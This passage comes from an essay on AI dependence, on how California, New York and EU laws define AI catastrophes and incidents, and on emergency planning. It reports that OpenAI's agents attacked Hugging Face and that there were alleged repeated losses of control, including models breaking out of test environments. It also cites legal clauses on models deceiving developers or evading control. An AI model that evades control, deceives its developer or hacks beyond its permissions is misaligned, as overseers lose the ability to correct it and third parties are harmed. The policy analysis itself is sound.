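Dependence is another reason, and it can begin before AI is good enough to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people are less willing to train for a job they expect AI to take over, and firms are less willing to train them. With fewer skilled people available, employers become more eager to use AI. Network effects increase the pressure on individuals to use AI too. If most job applicants write their cover letters with AI, someone who refuses may be at a disadvantage.

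Withdrawal also becomes harder as more people earn a living from the technology. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", workers, suppliers and investors who would defend AI because their incomes depend on it. He also describes how early choices become fixed. Before the American Civil War, US railways used more than twenty incompatible track widths, and the Union's victory did much to make one of them the standard. Once the tracks and trains are built, a country can't easily switch to another width. Some AI releases are even harder to undo, because a developer can't recall an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it.

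But companies have reversed some decisions about AI quite quickly. X restricted Grok's public image generator within about two weeks of the surge in abuse, and OpenAI stopped training its main research model after the Hugging Face attack. A company can withdraw a product or a model when it wants to, but these cases aren't evidence that a whole society could stop using a technology that its hospitals and banks rely on.

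Societies have restricted older technologies even when those technologies had rich and well-organised defenders. Governments made cars safer after almost everyone had come to depend on them, and the American nuclear industry accepted much stricter supervision after Three Mile Island. More than 50 countries banned asbestos after building it into homes, ships and factories.

Competition is also less of an obstacle when rules apply to everyone. A company that gives up a profitable feature on its own may lose out to competitors, but the EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent covers every provider that serves the European market. A government can therefore solve some problems that a single company cannot. Rivalry between states is harder to regulate because no government has authority over them all.

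A single technology may pose both a problem and a predicament, as asbestos did. Putting asbestos into new buildings was a problem, and a ban solved it. The asbestos already in old buildings is closer to a predicament, at least for some decades, because workers have to manage it safely until someone removes it. Open-weight AI models already in circulation are also closer to a predicament, but a decision to use a new AI system in a court or a benefits office is still a problem, because officials can refuse the system, test it first or cancel the contract.

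An organisation that relies on AI can lose the human skills it would need to stop using it. A hospital can bring back an old procedure if it still employs people who know how to carry it out. If the last of them retired ten years ago, it has to train new staff first, and there may be no one left to teach them. An organisation could measure its dependence by working without its AI tools for a day each year, much as nuclear plants hold emergency drills. A hospital that manages the day with some delays could still give the tools up, but one that has to send its patients elsewhere could not do so for the time being, even if its contract with the supplier allowed it.

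## How laws and emergency planners define an AI catastrophe

If a hospital's AI tools failed and sixty patients died as a result, this probably wouldn't count as a catastrophe under the new laws on powerful AI models in California and New York. In the European Union, a single death would be enough to make the failure a "serious incident".

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The central term in California's law, SB 53, is "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, in a "single incident". A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three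 things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Sixty deaths in a hospital are more than 50, but they fit none of these descriptions if the tools simply recommended the wrong doses.

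Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Every developer of a frontier model must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. An incident is critical if a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm, or if even one person is injured because of a loss of control over a model or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). It is also critical if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

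New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that amendments signed in March 2026 brought the act into line with SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk. The main difference is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. Both states require developers to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. This supports Ziosi's view in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's choices matter well beyond the state. The definitions may not last, because a presidential order directs federal agencies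 to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome.

Two of the four tests for a disaster have counterparts in the state laws. "Single incident" sets a boundary, and "materially contribute" is a weaker version of the cause test, which requires AI deployment to be the main source of the harm. Neither state's law includes disruption or a community's capacity to cope. Fifty-one serious injuries could overwhelm a small town but not New York City's hospitals, and the law treats both cases the same. A fixed number is probably justified because it is easier for a company to apply than a judgement about a town's hospitals.

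The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident without numerical thresholds. It is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The OECD's draft definition is similar. Once the relevant part of the Act applies, providers will have to report serious incidents to national regulators, as Wei and Heim (2025) explain in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. That duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as many medical ones. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office.

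"Systemic risk" is a separate category in the AI Act. It covers risks that come from the most capable general-purpose models and could spread widely, affecting public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The model's provider must assess and reduce these risks before any harm occurs.

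### Small losses for ten million people

Suppose a company builds a budgeting assistant on another firm's frontier model and sells it to ten million people, each of whom loses a little money. The table gives the likely results for four versions of this example.

| What happens | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw costs each customer $50, or $500 million in total | No, the total is too small | Only if many small losses add up to serious harm to property |
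| A flaw costs each customer $120, or $1.2 billion in total | No, a mere flaw fits none of the three descriptions | Same as above |
| The assistant, unsupervised, tricks each customer out of $120 | Perhaps, if ten million thefts are a "single incident" | Same as above |
| The assistant charges some customers more because of their ethnicity | No, unless it also amounts to theft on a huge scale | Probably, as a breach of fundamental rights |

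The third version is the hardest to classify under United States law. If one faulty update made the assistant cheat everyone on the same night, a court might well accept that as a single incident, but that would be much harder to argue if it cheated people a few dollars at a time over two years. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an earlier draft of SB 53 covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Two years of cheating is clearly a course of conduct, but the final law omits both that term and "scheme". It also lowered the threshold from more than 100 deaths or injuries to more than 50, making it stricter than the draft about sudden harm but more lenient about gradual harm.

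SB 53 and the New York State Senate's text of the amended act also exclude any fall in the value of "equity", so if the assistant had persuaded people to buy shares that then collapsed, their losses might not count.

The company that sold the assistant would have no duty to report in either state, because firms that only build on other companies' models are not frontier developers. Britain's 1931 asbestos rules similarly left out the workers who installed asbestos products. In the EU, a budgeting assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, so any duty to report would again fall on the developer of the underlying model. Ten million small losses from arithmetic errors would not count as a systemic risk under the AI Act, which limits that term to risks from the special capabilities of the most powerful models.

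The customers still have some protection. Consumer law already deals with companies that take small sums from many people, and the RAISE Act leaves other legal remedies in place. Robodebt's victims won compensation through a class action, without a law about AI. But a class action begins after someone has noticed the pattern, and incident reporting is meant to help officials notice it sooner.

The American thresholds would have missed most slow disasters. Asbestos still kills about a hundred times as many people in Britain each year as SB 53's threshold requires, but they die one at a time, from exposures at different workplaces in different decades. If an AI product killed people in the same way, no single incident would pass the threshold.

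### The Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was sudden and had clear dates, so it ought to suit these laws better. But at a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Legal researchers at LawAI think it is "far from clear" whether the attack would require a report under the laws of California or New York, or a similar law in Illinois.

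Nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The best argument for a duty to report would rely on the clause about deceiving the developer. That clause excludes tests designed to elicit the deception, and lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test counts as one.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, regards the gap as a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but has since asked for a stronger law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could break through another company's security and expose confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI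 calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* gives the proposed wording, which closely matches the Hugging Face attack and so might not cover a different kind of accident.

The federal bill has a simpler remedy. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four triggers for a report require no harm. Any loss of control over a model would be enough. The author, who is not a lawyer, takes this to mean that a developer would have 72 hours to report any model that broke out of its test environment. On that reading, OpenAI might have had to report most of the 80 or more losses of control that California's attorney general alleges, including those before the attack on Hugging Face.

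A shorter reporting deadline alone would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI announced its responsibility the day after discovering it, well within even New York's 72-hour limit. Only a report on the warning signs in May and June could have given officials useful information.

The public would learn little from the reports. Both states exempt them from freedom-of-information laws, and California's emergency office will publish only anonymous totals once a year. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first edition. Some secrecy makes sense because a detailed report could teach someone how to repeat an attack, but it also prevents outsiders from spotting patterns across incidents. Robodebt survived partly because the tribunal didn't publish its rulings against it.

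### Reporting harm that is spread thinly

Reporting could still work for gradual harm if people other than the developers also submitted reports. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries and found a useful model in the system for agricultural pesticides, which can harm both the workers who spray them and the people who eat the crops. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and hospitals submit reports, which pass through state governments and several federal agencies. A doctor doesn't have to prove that a pesticide is dangerous, because someone else can compare the reports.

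For the budgeting assistant, this would mean collecting reports from banks, debt advisers and consumer groups. A customer who has lost $120 may blame themselves and tell nobody, but a bank that sees the same odd payment from 5,000 accounts knows that something is wrong. Both state laws let members of the public report critical safety incidents. The agencies must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, and in either case the incident has to meet the definition.

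Wei and Heim also explain that one reporting system can't easily help governments both learn from mistakes and hold someone accountable, because people who expect a fine have a reason to stay silent. American aviation handles this with at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of staff, alongside ordinary regulation. The RAISE Act is aimed more at accountability. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the state's attorney general set up an AI enforcement unit in November 2026. The threat of penalties should encourage companies to report the incidents they must report, but it also gives them a reason to describe a doubtful case as a near miss.

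Reporting systems can record most events of a given kind even when each one is minor. A study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the Federal Aviation Administration's records included 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. However, a bird strike is easier to recognise than a misleading answer from a chatbot, because an airline can usually find any damage to the aircraft.

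### AI in emergency plans

Emergency planners have to prepare before they know what will happen, so they work with hazards rather than incidents. Ali Asgary, who teaches disaster and emergency management in Toronto, argues in York University's *We need to prepare for the public safety hazards* that AI belongs in their plans. He divides AI hazards into unintentional ones, such as a fault in a system that controls trains or electricity, and intentional ones, in which someone uses AI to do harm. He adds a third class for AI that escapes human control, because people could cause this deliberately or by accident.

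Planners compare hazards with a risk matrix, a grid that plots how often a hazard happens against how bad it is. In Asgary's version, a hazard that is low on both needs no further action, one that is medium on both needs monitoring, and one that is high on either needs active measures to reduce it. Writing around 2023, he complained that governments had hardly included AI in such matrices and that their guidelines dealt mainly with bias and individual rights.

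The budgeting assistant is a high risk under Asgary's rule because it harms people so often, even though each loss is small. His matrix therefore covers the gradual harm that the state laws don't. But the rule is too broad, since it would also make the common cold a high risk. A planner would need to weigh frequency and severity together, and there is little data on either for many AI hazards.

It is also doubtful that AI is a single hazard. A driverless train accident and a frozen banking system need different responders, and a hospital's plan for a power cut should work whether a storm or a faulty AI system caused it. AI deserves separate attention mainly where it could make a plan's assumptions wrong. Plans often assume that help will come from the next town. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham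 House, describes a simultaneous failure of the major AI providers that brings down banking, health care and food distribution in many countries. The next town would have lost the same systems, as in Quarantelli's catastrophes. Some responders' own software might also have stopped working.

British planners separate acute risks, such as an explosion or a flood, from chronic ones, which gradually weaken the economy or national security. The 2023 National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious dangers, classed AI as a chronic risk, and in 2025 the government published a separate analysis of chronic risks. This lets planners address gradual harm without treating it as an emergency. But AI can pose both kinds of risk. If hospital staff slowly lose skills because they rely on AI, a software failure can turn that loss into an emergency, and planners who treat AI only as a long-term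 policy issue may not have prepared for it.

### What the label would change

Declaring a disaster usually gives a government additional powers for a limited time. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to decide in advance which conditions would trigger such powers over AI, subject to democratic control, and to develop technical means such as procedures for shutting a model down. Deciding beforehand is safer than improvising, because a frightened government is likely to ask for too much power. However, switching off a faulty model might stop an attack but leave a hospital that depends on the model unable to treat patients, so the usefulness of a shutdown depends on what backup is available.

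SB 53 requires developers to report to an emergency office, which collects, reviews and summarises the reports but can't order anyone to stop using a model. The legal label "catastrophic" therefore leads to reporting and review rather than the rescue that the label "disaster" can trigger under ordinary emergency law.

Victims might gain the most from the disaster label, because disaster relief normally comes before anyone has settled who was at fault. Some victims of Robodebt, by contrast, will wait until 2028 for individual payments. But relief for an AI disaster is not guaranteed. The Stafford Act, the main American law on federal disaster aid, defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe or, whatever its cause, a fire, flood or explosion. A president might interpret this broadly, as happened with Covid-19 in 2020, but an AI failure that emptied bank accounts without causing a fire,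 flood or explosion would fit the definition poorly. The RAISE Act offers victims no money and creates no new right to sue.

The disaster label could harm victims most by making it harder to hold those responsible liable. If the public blames the hospital deaths on "AI", it may pay less attention to the manager who dismissed the pharmacists or the supplier that skipped a test. Companies often try to escape contracts by claiming that an extraordinary event was beyond their control, and an official disaster declaration might help them. The RAISE Act expressly leaves a large developer free to argue that another person or "factor" was responsible. Wilkinson and colleagues list misattribution among the dangers of a crisis, alongside panic and misinformation. Public relief could further shield the firm if taxpayers paid the victims and the government never recovered the money from it.

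Insurers care less about whether an event is called a disaster than about whether many customers suffer losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance every year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. If the failures are independent, the insurer will get about ten claims in an average year and rarely more than twenty. If all the firms rely on one model that fails for everyone at once, the insurer will get no claims in most years and $1 billion in claims about once a century. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but the second could bankrupt the insurer. Insurers commonly exclude war and nuclear accidents for this reason. If they came to treat AI failures the same way, a firm might learn nothing from the label "AI disaster" except that its policy would not pay. Better incident reports would help insurers estimate how often failures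 coincide.

An investigation would probably be the most valuable consequence. SB 53's reporting form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Air crash investigators would collect much more than that. After the Hugging Face attack, outside researchers had six days at OpenAI, on terms that excluded the safeguards from their review. A law could instead give investigators access whenever an incident passed some threshold, which could be lower than the one for a disaster.

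Calling something a disaster attracts attention and implies a duty to the people it hurt, which especially helps victims whom nobody would otherwise count. But emergency powers suit harm that ends, and someone who loses a career over ten years needs retraining and a pension more than a state of emergency. A legislature can also provide most of the label's benefits without declaring a disaster. It can create a compensation fund, a right to sue or an investigating agency, and choose rules that fit slow harm.

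### Whether strong rules need a disaster first

Many people who want stronger rules for AI expect to get them only after something terrible happens. Wilkinson and colleagues make the most careful case for this view. They think that rivalry between the United States and China, weak international institutions and the power of private companies make a binding global agreement almost impossible at present, but that a crisis could change this by forcing quicker decisions and weakening opponents. They cite the nuclear safety rules that followed Chernobyl, the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, and the stronger national cyber authorities that followed the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack.

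The paper acknowledges that crises have not reliably produced good governance, and it gives the disjointed global response to Covid-19 as a cautionary example. In its case studies, the response went best where institutions, experts and monitoring already existed. So even if a disaster does lead to strong rules, much of the work has to be done beforehand.

California and New York passed laws on frontier models before any AI disaster had happened, which shows that legislators can act on foresight. These laws mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents. Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits of compliance from 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. None of the three states requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

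The Hugging Face attack was a small test of the theory. Within a day of OpenAI's announcement, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) quoted Texas congressman Greg Casar demanding mandatory independent testing and disclosure. In September the lawmakers who wrote the three state laws called the attack a "warning shot", but they proposed a pact that the companies would negotiate among themselves and outsiders would verify. Their reason, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), was that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. A believer in the theory can reply that the attack wasn't bad enough to count as a test.

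Other cases suggest that a disaster is neither necessary nor sufficient for strict regulation. Three Mile Island led to much stricter supervision of American nuclear plants, though it did almost no physical harm to the people nearby, and Grok's images led to an EU ban within a year. Asbestos killed people for most of a century before countries banned it. Visible harm with an obvious culprit seems to matter more than the number of deaths. These examples are mostly national or regional, so they don't refute Wilkinson and colleagues, who mainly study agreement between rival powers. But their case studies are all crises, and a fair test would also need agreements that countries reached without a crisis.

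The theory offers the least hope for gradual harm, which may never produce the moment of alarm the theory relies on. Legislators could create such a moment by extending the idea of triggers agreed in advance. A law might require a public inquiry once a regulator had received, say, 100,000 similar complaints about one AI product, however small each loss and however long the complaints took to arrive. The inquiry would begin even if only one in a hundred of the budgeting assistant's customers complained.
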